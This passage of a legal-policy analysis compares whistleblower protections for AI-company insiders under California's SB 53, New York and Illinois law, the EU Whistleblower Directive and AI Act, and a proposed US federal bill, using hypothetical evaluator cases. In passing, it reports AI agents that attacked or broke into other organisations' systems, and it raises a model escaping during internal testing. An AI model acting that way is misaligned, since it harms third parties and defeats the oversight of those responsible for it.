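Contractors are the largest group that SB 53 leaves out. National laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors who report safety problems, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 also omits the outside organisations that evaluate models under confidentiality agreements. Some of the people who told the *Financial Times* about OpenAI's shortened tests may have been outside testers. SB 53 would not clearly protect such testers from losing work if they reported to the Attorney General, so they would have little legal reason to go to the state rather than a newspaper.

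A contractor might still persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this is possible for people who work full-time for one company on long contracts, and Greenberg Traurig warns employers that California defines "employee" broadly. Such a ruling would help some contractors after they report, but few would want to rely on getting one.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of people to harm themselves over several years, there might be no single incident involving more than 50 of them. Florida's 2026 lawsuit links GPT-4o to several deaths, which happened separately and not in any of the three ways SB 53 lists. An employee who foresaw these deaths could not have reported them as a catastrophic risk. But the employee could have reported the company to a government agency if they reasonably believed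 it was deceiving its customers, because section 1102.5 covers violations of any state or federal law. The person who leaked Meta's chatbot rules could perhaps have reported on the same grounds.

Neither section protects a disclosure to a journalist, even if the danger is imminent and the authorities have done nothing. The EU directive does protect public disclosure under set conditions. In California, someone who reported to the Attorney General and then spoke to a newspaper would still be protected for the report. But the company could fire them for talking to the newspaper, as Boeing did with its two auditors, though it would have to convince a court that this was the real reason.

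### How the protections became narrower

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and the state's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties. Legislators removed much of this coverage in the last weeks before the bill passed. They replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

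A spokesman for Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details afterwards, and his staff would not name the people involved, so it is hard to say who asked for which changes.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower law. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would lead to more unfair use of the law, and that companies worried about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. These concerns are a fair argument against protecting disclosures to the press, but a weaker one against letting contractors report confidentially to the Attorney General, who has little reason to pass a company's secrets to its competitors.

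Wiener called the protection for reports of dangers that break no law a "bold new step" and said it was the first he knew of. It is new for AI, but the newspaper found similar protections in federal transport laws and in California's health-care law. A better defence of SB 53 is that it widens what employees can report as a violation. Any employee, not only the safety staff, can now tell the authorities that their company has misled the public about catastrophic risk, hidden an incident or ignored its framework. In Bullock and Arnold's example of a company that hides its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the false statements about the test results would now probably be illegal.

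This advantage is smaller at frontier developers with less revenue. They are also barred from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, so their employees can report them if they do. But the $1 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and SB 53 sets no fine of its own for the others.

### What the Attorney General can do with a report

Covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and an older law requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. The Institute for Law & AI finds that SB 53 does not require reports to the authorities to be anonymous or confidential, and Luskin makes a similar criticism, but both overlook the older law's protection.

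The hotline's confidentiality rule covers only the initial review, and a report sent some other way may not get even that protection. The Attorney General may pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the statute does not list the risk to the employee. Its rules for the annual summaries do mention employees' confidentiality, so legislators evidently considered the problem there but not when they wrote the rules for sharing reports. An insider worried about exposure might reasonably ask a lawyer to make the report.

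A bigger weakness is that SB 53 would protect the evaluator in Case B for warning about a lawful danger, but nobody would have a duty to act on the warning. The law lets the Attorney General sue large developers that break its transparency rules, but gives no express power to delay a model or order stronger safeguards because the model is dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the Attorney General has "no clear mandate" without a violation, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to force companies to change, and that no federal authority has established responsibility for such risks. The statute sets no deadline for the Attorney General to investigate or reply, although it requires companies to send monthly updates about internal reports.

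The Attorney General can also use other laws, and in November 2026 sued OpenAI under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes after OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company. Such a case is easier to bring once harm has occurred. Before then, a warning may have its main effect if it is passed on to a governor or legislator, who could question the company or propose a new law. They might also draw public attention to the danger without the evaluator contacting a journalist.

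### The first year

No court appears to have ruled on a retaliation claim under section 1107.1 in the law's first eleven months, and the state has not published how many employees have reported. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI does not test section 1107.1, because the company dismissed Kim in September 2025, before the section took effect.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual, anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents. These summaries should provide the first official figures. The Attorney General's summary will not give a full count of protected disclosures, because it need not include reports from other employees under section 1102.5, reports to federal authorities or concerns raised only inside companies. A low number could mean that few people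 trust the channel, that companies are solving problems internally, or that there was little to report.

There is little evidence on whether the state could judge a technical warning. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, reported that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. They hope the law will force California to develop the expertise to test technical claims, such as one about biological weapons. One expert could hardly do that alone. They also want the Office of Emergency Services to demand detailed risk assessments from companies, so that less depends on employees risking their careers. This is a sensible idea, but SB 53 does not expressly let that office decide what the assessments must contain.

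Many questions about how to apply the law remain open. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), listed choices California still faced, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that the state is recruiting people who know the subject.

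Even the list of companies the law covers is uncertain. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. By July METR (2026) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies subject to the new state and European rules. Google and Anthropic easily exceed $500 million in revenue, so whether they count as large depends on how much computing they used to train a model. Companies seldom publish this figure, but it includes computing used for fine-tuning, so both probably qualify. Whether xAI counts as large could depend on its affiliates' revenue, which is included in its total.

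An evaluator who works with the models may know whether their employer has passed the computing threshold, but an employee in another department may not. Section 1107.1 doesn't apply if the company is not a frontier developer, even if the employee's belief about the danger is reasonable. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027.

### New York and Illinois

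New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53 but not its whistleblower provisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York relies instead on section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers all industries and is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It protects former employees and many independent contractors. They can report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims and no list of ways in which a model must cause the harm. The law protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress and state legislatures, but not leaks to a newspaper. Unlike SB 53, it usually requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger. The evaluator in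 Case B would have a simpler claim in New York, even if the model could only help with an ordinary bombing.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its protections for covered employees closely follow California's, except that they can report to the state's emergency management agency as well as to its attorney general. SB 315 also amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation for disclosing a violation of SB 315 in good faith. METR points out that this provision does not say who must receive the disclosure. It may therefore protect an employee who tells a journalist. No court has tested this reading, and a company would probably argue that the legislature did not intend it. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins only in 2028, so the evaluator in Case A could not rely on the provision to disclose skipped tests before then. The evaluator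 in Case B could not rely on it at all, because it does not cover lawful dangers.

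## The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

SB 53 protects reports to a short list of recipients that does not include journalists. European law can protect an insider who goes to the press, though usually only after an official report has failed. Since 2 August 2026 this protection has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An employee who suffers retaliation therefore normally sues under national law, such as Irish, French or German law, and the details vary by country.

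### How the directive came to cover AI

The directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy, and an annex lists the individual laws. The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), came later and contains no amendment adding it to that list. Instead, one sentence in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

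Most of the AI Act, including Article 87, applies from 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had to follow the Act's rules for new models since August 2025. But until 2 August 2026, the AI Office had no power to enforce these rules, and an employee who reported a breach could not count on protection from retaliation.

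Before August 2026, Karl Koch of AIWI argued that the directive might already cover some reports about AI through its product safety rules (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). The European Commission was more cautious, saying that protection would not apply automatically until that date unless a report also concerned an area the directive already covered (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The disagreement now matters mainly to people who reported before August 2026 and lost their jobs for it.

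### Whom the directive protects, and how

The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including current and former employees, job applicants, trainees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members and people who work for contractors or suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. An outside tester of the kind SB 53 leaves out would have a claim in the EU if the company cancelled their contract for reporting a breach.

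To be protected, an insider needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach the directive covers. An insider who makes an honest mistake keeps the protection. Insiders can also report attempts to hide a breach, or a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. According to the directive's recitals (its introductory notes), an insider's motives are irrelevant, and unsubstantiated rumours and fully public information do not qualify.

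Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel that keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential. An impartial person or department must follow up and give feedback within about three months. Employees don't have to use this channel before going to an authority.

Only authorised staff may learn who made a report, or see details that could identify the reporter, unless the reporter explicitly agrees. National law can require disclosure in an investigation or court case, for instance to let an accused person defend themselves, but the authority must normally warn the reporter first. Member states must penalise anyone who breaches confidentiality. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel but has no comparable ban on exposing the person who used it.

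Under the Directive, an employee has to show only that they made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had "duly justified grounds". In California, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the employer's decision. The European rule would help most when the timing looks suspicious but nobody outside the company can see the personnel file.

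The directive also overrides promises of secrecy. An insider who makes a protected report does not violate a confidentiality agreement or incur liability for revealing trade secrets, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They are also not liable for obtaining the information, unless they committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get it. Employees cannot sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement. If OpenAI had used its old exit agreements in the EU, those agreements could not have legally prevented a former employee from reporting a covered breach.

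Member states must provide full compensation for retaliation and access to interim relief, which can stop the retaliation while a case continues. The directive does not offer rewards like the SEC's, so an insider can recover what they lost but cannot expect a large payment.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in late November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a company the office supervises can use the tool, including contractors and shareholders. The European Commission accepts reports in any official EU language, with supporting documents. Each reporter gets a secure inbox where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions anonymously. The inbox addresses a weakness of leaks, because an anonymous newspaper source cannot easily help officials who take up the story.

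According to Pingen, the AI Office has committed to confirming receipt of a report within seven working days and telling the whistleblower within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases. California's Attorney General has no such deadlines.

Three staff members receive all reports made through the AI Office's whistleblowing channel, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The AI Office promised to meet the confidentiality standards that the directive sets for national authorities, a commitment AIWI called unprecedented for an EU body. AIWI is not a neutral judge, because it advised on the channel's policies, and it acknowledged that it could not verify how the protections work in practice.

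The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received or what the AI Office did about them. Those figures would help insiders who doubt that anyone would act. Without them, the deadlines are promises that insiders cannot easily verify, like the companies' assurances about their internal channels.

The AI Office has a separate complaint form that is easy to confuse with the whistleblower tool. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves on this form and does not accept complaints through it about the duties of general-purpose model providers. An AI company employee who used this form by mistake could lose their anonymity and have their report rejected.

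### What counts as a breach

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The company must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find flaws, and document this work. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

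Because the AI Act imposes a duty to mitigate risks, releasing a model with inadequate safeguards can itself be a breach in the EU. Many whistleblowers' warnings about danger can therefore also be reports of lawbreaking. In California, by contrast, a company that runs its promised tests and describes the results honestly may release a dangerous model without breaking SB 53.

In July 2026 the EU changed parts of the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but it did not change the whistleblower rules. None of the 43 amendments to the AI Act in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, alters Article 87. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not amend the Whistleblower Directive either. The Omnibus did, however, change the duties that insiders can accuse a company of breaching.

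Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can break the ban without intending such use if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The xAI workers who told journalists about requests for child sexual abuse material had roughly this kind of information. Someone in the EU who discovered a similar problem today could report it to the AI Office and claim protection.

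The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, failing to meet those rules is not a breach, so anyone who reports it would need to rely on another law. The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which are the most relevant to staff at frontier developers.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

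The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

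It is less clear how readily the AI Office will use these powers. It prefers to start by discussing with a company whether it is following the rules, in what the Office calls technical compliance dialogues. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is a small team for supervising companies with thousands of employees, but it is much more expertise than California has announced. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office and national authorities.

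Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. By October it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, says the AI Office acted because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Nothing published suggests that a whistleblower prompted these questions.

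Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, so a model that escapes during internal testing is a difficult case. An employee who reported such an escape would probably still have reasonable grounds to believe the Act applied, because the AI Office has been asking about it.

### When going to the press is protected

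Article 15 of the directive protects public disclosures. This means making information available to the public, whether through a newspaper, social media or a campaign group. The recitals also mention elected officials, so an insider who writes to a member of parliament may have to meet the same conditions as one who calls a reporter. The information must still concern a breach that the directive covers, and one of these conditions must hold:

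- The insider reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
- The insider has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The directive's examples are an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage.
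- The insider has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation, or that the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. This could be because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

An insider who meets one of these conditions gets the same protection from dismissal and lawsuits as someone who reports to a regulator. An anonymous source also qualifies if the company later identifies them. By contrast, the two Boeing auditors had no protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for speaking to a reporter, even if they had tried other channels first. Some European countries have separate laws that protect people who go directly to the press, and Article 15 leaves those in place.

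An insider who reported first to the company and then to an authority, waiting the full period each time, could spend six to nine months before the authority's failure to act met this condition. By contrast, Vox's reporting changed OpenAI's exit agreements within a week. In nine months, a frontier developer may release another model or two, and the original problem may no longer interest a newspaper.

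An authority can also close this route with a modest response. According to the recitals, the response should be judged by objective criteria, including whether the authority assessed the claims and tried to end the breach. If the AI Office began a compliance dialogue with the company, a court might well consider that appropriate, even if the model stayed on sale and the public knew nothing about the problem. The insider would then have to stay silent or risk losing protection.

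Respondents to AIWI's survey doubted that officials would understand a report or act on it. For such doubts to justify skipping the wait, the directive requires a low prospect of success because of "the particular circumstances of the case". General distrust of regulators would probably not be enough, and neither would the AI Office's small staff. An insider who had seen managers deleting the relevant records would have a better argument.

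The AI Office's anonymous inbox makes it harder to argue that an official report would risk retaliation. Someone could still argue this if the company could guess their identity from the report's contents, for example because only four people knew about a test. Even then, a court might ask why a newspaper article containing the same facts was safer.

Insiders also have to limit what they reveal, because the directive removes liability only for information they reasonably believed was necessary to expose the breach. Someone could tell a newspaper that a model's safeguards fail without explaining how to defeat them. This limit partly answers the concern that public disclosures about AI could spread dangerous knowledge, though an insider under stress may misjudge what is necessary.

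The directive's duty of confidentiality applies to companies and authorities that receive reports, but not to journalists. A person who goes to the press therefore depends on the journalist's promise and on national laws about sources.

### Halet v. Luxembourg

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees freedom of expression, offers a second form of protection for people who leak to the press, even if the conduct they reveal broke no law. The Convention is separate from EU law and binds 46 countries, including Britain.

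Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which obtained favourable tax agreements for multinational companies. A colleague had already copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents, and a journalist had used some of them in a television programme. Halet contacted the journalist in May 2012 and later gave him 16 more documents, 14 of them tax returns. PwC identified Halet through an internal investigation and dismissed him. A criminal court convicted him of theft and breach of professional secrecy, among other offences. His appeal left him with a fine of €1,000.

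The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) applied six criteria that it had first set out in a 2008 judgment:

- whether the person had another suitable channel for the disclosure;
- whether the information was authentic;
- whether the person acted in good faith;
- how much the public interest favoured disclosure;
- how much harm the disclosure caused;
- how severe the punishment was.

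The court weighs the criteria together, and none takes priority. It found that Halet had been entitled to go to the media because PwC's tax work was legal, so there was no wrongdoing for an internal channel to correct. It also found that the documents' contribution to an important debate about tax avoidance outweighed the harm to PwC and its clients. The court therefore ruled that Luxembourg had violated Halet's freedom of expression.

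This reasoning could help someone who discloses a danger that breaks no law, although the court gives more weight to disclosures about illegal acts. A model that could contribute to mass deaths is plainly a matter of public interest. But the court also considers the harm a disclosure causes, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could cause far more harm than publishing tax returns.

The test is hard to apply in advance. Halet lost in the Luxembourg courts and, in 2021, before a smaller panel of the European court. Voorhoof (2023) reports in *Case law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection* that he then won before the Grand Chamber by twelve votes to five. By then, more than ten years had passed since he gave the journalist the documents. The ruling also concerned a criminal conviction imposed by a state, so a person dismissed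 by a private company would first have to persuade a national court to apply the same principles to the employer. Lawyers can cite the case to defend a source who has already leaked, but it offers little assurance to someone deciding whether to leak.

### The evaluator in Dublin

Suppose the evaluator in Case A, whose employer skipped promised tests, works in Dublin for an American company that sells its models in the EU. The AI Act requires adequate evaluation, and the skipped tests are good evidence that the evaluation was inadequate, although the Act does not expressly require a company to keep every promise in its safety framework. The evaluator can report this to the AI Office without telling a manager first, and would keep their protection even if the AI Office later decided that the tests the company did run were sufficient.

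Going straight to a newspaper would be much riskier. The evaluator does not know whether the model is dangerous, so they would struggle to claim that the danger is imminent or manifest. They would normally have to report to an authority first and wait at least three months, unless there were signs that the company was altering its test records.

Case B assumes the company broke no law. In practice, an evaluator in Dublin who believes a model's safeguards will not hold could often argue that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act sets no minimum number of victims in its definition of the risk. The evaluator needs only reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach, so the directive could protect them even if experts later sided with the managers.

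If the evaluator accepts that the company did everything the AI Act requires, the directive no longer helps, but Irish law does. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 also covers information suggesting that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one has broken the law. The directive allows member states to add this protection but does not require it, so the same evaluator in another member state might have no protection.

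In Case B the evaluator also has a reasonable argument for going to the press immediately. The model is already available, deaths are irreversible, and the directive requires only that the breach "may" constitute an imminent or manifest danger. But the evaluator cannot say how likely an attack is, and a judge might conclude there was time to contact the AI Office. No court appears to have applied Article 15 to a dangerous AI model, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting first.

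Differences between national laws create further uncertainty. Member states decide whether their authorities must follow up on anonymous reports, and they set their own penalties for retaliation. Some national laws list the EU laws they cover. If a country has not added the AI Act to its list, an employer might argue that that country's courts cannot protect the employee, despite Article 87.

Much of the evaluator's pay may also come as shares in the American parent company. An employer generally cannot remove Irish protections by writing Californian law into the contract of someone who habitually works in Ireland. But the parent company usually grants the shares under a separate American agreement. An Irish court could order compensation for lost shares, but making the parent company hand them over might be harder.

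### The evaluator in San Francisco

The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An evaluator in San Francisco could report the same breach to the AI Office as a colleague in Dublin, but AIWI warns that someone employed in California would not get the EU's protection from retaliation.

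American law would not clearly protect that report either. In Case A, California protects the evaluator for telling a government agency about a breach of state or federal law, but it is unclear whether a European agency counts. A breach of the AI Act alone would not qualify. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers confidential reports to federal, state and local officials, so the company might sue the evaluator for sending its test records to Brussels. AIWI suggests some Americans could get protection by also reporting to the SEC if the company had misled its shareholders. They would need to follow the SEC's procedure and should consult a lawyer first.

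The evaluator in Case B would have legal protection for warning California's Attorney General, at least if the danger meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General has no clear power to make the company strengthen its safeguards. The AI Office can order changes to a model sold in Europe, but the evaluator would have to rely on staying anonymous. The evaluator could warn both, but if the company learned of the report to the Attorney General, it might guess who had written to the AI Office.

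Neither evaluator in San Francisco could use Article 15 to justify a leak, even to a newspaper in Paris. The same limit applies to most people who build frontier models, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta employ most of their technical staff in the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Britain left the EU before member states had to implement the directive, so DeepMind's staff there depend on British whistleblower law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The directive is most useful to people at European developers such as Mistral, and to the smaller number who work in the EU offices of American companies.

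## The proposed US federal protections

A federal law could protect insiders nationwide, including where California's statutes don't apply. The most developed proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, even if the danger they describe isn't illegal, but it would not protect leaks to journalists.

### Telling a reporter under existing federal law

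Federal protection for someone who talks to a journalist depends mainly on who employs them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect the two Boeing auditors, but federal employees can rely on the broader phrase "any disclosure" in the Whistleblower Protection Act.

Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who worked armed and undercover on passenger flights, benefited from that wording. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its marshals about a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save on hotels. MacLean complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office. When neither acted, he told an MSNBC reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed its decision within a day of the story. It later identified MacLean as the source and dismissed him in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information.

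The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the government argued that an agency's secrecy regulations counted as law, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute, so "law" alone had to mean something narrower. When the government warned that the ruling would endanger the public, Chief Justice Roberts replied that Congress or the president could address that danger.

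MacLean had revealed what he believed was a substantial and specific danger to public safety, the same kind of danger that the AI bill covers. An air marshal could therefore tell a journalist about such a danger and keep his legal protection, but an AI evaluator could not.

The First Amendment doesn't stop private companies from punishing employees who talk to the press, because it restricts only the government. The National Labor Relations Act gives private employees a narrow right to talk to reporters, which can apply when they act together, or on behalf of colleagues, to improve their pay or working conditions. OpenAI employees who told Vox about the threat to their equity might have qualified, because equity is part of their pay.

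A warning that a model could help someone plan an attack is about public safety, so neither evaluator could easily rely on this right. The labour law also excludes supervisors and independent contractors. Employees can lose its protection if they knowingly make false claims, or if they attack the company's product without linking this to a dispute about their work. A company would probably describe a leak about its model as such an attack.

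### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version. The main reason for the bill was restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Grassley had questioned OpenAI about such agreements the year before.

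The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It isn't limited to frontier developers or even to AI companies, because an employer is anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work. A nurse who reported a hospital's dangerous use of a diagnostic model could claim protection. Three kinds of problem qualify:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
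- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the danger an employee reports does not have to reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. An employee reporting a security lapse does not have to show any danger to the public. In either case, the employee may be mistaken, as long as their belief was reasonable. This is stricter than the good-faith standard Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, because an honest employee whose belief was unreasonable would have no claim.

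The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is the most disputed part of the bill. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), an analysis of the bill published by AIWI, finds no precedent for the phrase in federal whistleblower law. It argues that employees would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. It recommends deleting the phrase and protecting any report of a substantial and specific danger.

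Their point about proof is somewhat overstated, because employees would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The phrase may also be meant to exclude reports about dangers that developers are already managing. Most frontier models pose some danger of this kind, and regulators would learn little from such reports. But the phrase could leave early reports unprotected. Suppose an evaluator discovers a danger on Monday morning and tells a manager that afternoon. If the company dismissed the evaluator on Tuesday, it could argue that the bill did not protect this first report, because the company had not yet failed to respond. Congress probably doesn't intend that result, and deleting the phrase would prevent it.

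Under the bill, employees could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or someone they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem. The bill does not require an outside agency to be federal, so a state attorney general may count, though Gitau and colleagues want Congress to name state officials in the text. Bullock and Arnold conclude that the bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, or concerns about highly speculative harms.

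The bill is almost entirely about retaliation. It does not require anyone to investigate a report or require officials to keep a whistleblower's name confidential, and it offers no rewards. Unlike SB 53, it also doesn't require companies to set up an anonymous internal channel. Employees who stay silent because they expect no one to act would have little more reason to report.

### From the Labor Department to court

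An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. John Barnett, the Boeing whistleblower, did not have this option under the aviation law he used, and the department spent nearly four years investigating his complaint.

The AI bill adopts that aviation law's procedures, apparently including its requirement that employees complain to the Labor Department within 90 days of the retaliation. Gitau and colleagues list much longer limits in the bill, such as six years from the retaliation, but these apply to the later step of going to court. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer could lose the claim before reaching that step. A clause setting a longer deadline for the first complaint would solve this.

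The burden of proof would be much like California's. Employees would have to show only that their report contributed to the company's decision, and the company would then have to justify that decision by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court confirmed in a 2024 Sarbanes-Oxley case, which used the same standard, that employees do not have to prove that their employer intended to retaliate. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a law firm's advice to employers, recommends a thorough personnel process that can show a decision was fair, consistent and justified. Such records could defeat a weak claim, but they could also make a retaliatory dismissal look routine.

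An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Of these remedies, SB 53 expressly offers only legal fees to an employee who reports a catastrophic risk.

The value of double back pay depends on whether it includes equity. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested, and cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. The median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, including roughly $240,000 to $312,000 that is not equity. If a court counted only the non-equity pay, an engineer out of work for a year would receive $480,000 to $624,000 in double back pay, about as much as they had lost. If the court included equity, they would receive $1.1 million.

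An engineer whose shares have risen in value would do worse. Suppose half of the $557,000 was equity and the shares had tripled since the company granted them. The year's loss would be about $1.1 million, and double back pay that excluded equity would cover only half of it. Other damages might make up some of the difference, but the engineer could not count on them when deciding whether to report.

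Companies could not use contracts to take these rights away. They also could not require employees to go through arbitration before seeking a remedy under the bill, so a dispute about a dangerous model could be heard in open court. Unlike the EU directive, however, the bill does not expressly release whistleblowers from liability for revealing trade secrets. An employee could argue that a trade-secret lawsuit was itself retaliation, but a court might not agree.

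### The skipped tests and the dangerous model under the bill

The skipped tests in Case A violate California's SB 53 if the company is a large frontier developer, but the federal bill covers only violations of federal law. Gitau and colleagues see the same problem with other state AI laws and want the bill to cover them.

The evaluator could look for a federal violation instead. If the company told customers or investors that it had run the tests, it may have broken federal rules against deceptive trade practices or securities fraud. If it published the framework but said nothing about the tests, a violation would be harder to argue. The evaluator could also call the skipped tests a failure to respond to a danger, but the tests were meant to find out whether a danger existed.

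An evaluator in California could still use the state's general whistleblower statute. The gap would matter more to a colleague in the same company's Texas office, who probably couldn't rely on California's employment protections even though the company would be breaking the same California law.

The evaluator in Case B has a better claim, because managers heard the warning and released the model anyway. The company would answer that it ran every test, added safeguards and discussed the objection, which together could amount to an appropriate response. The evaluator would reply that the response was not appropriate because the safeguards don't work.

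The evaluator would also need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific. Courts have interpreted these words in cases about federal employees, including one brought by Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making parks less safe. In 2008 an appeals court said that whether a danger is substantial and specific depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back in 2011.

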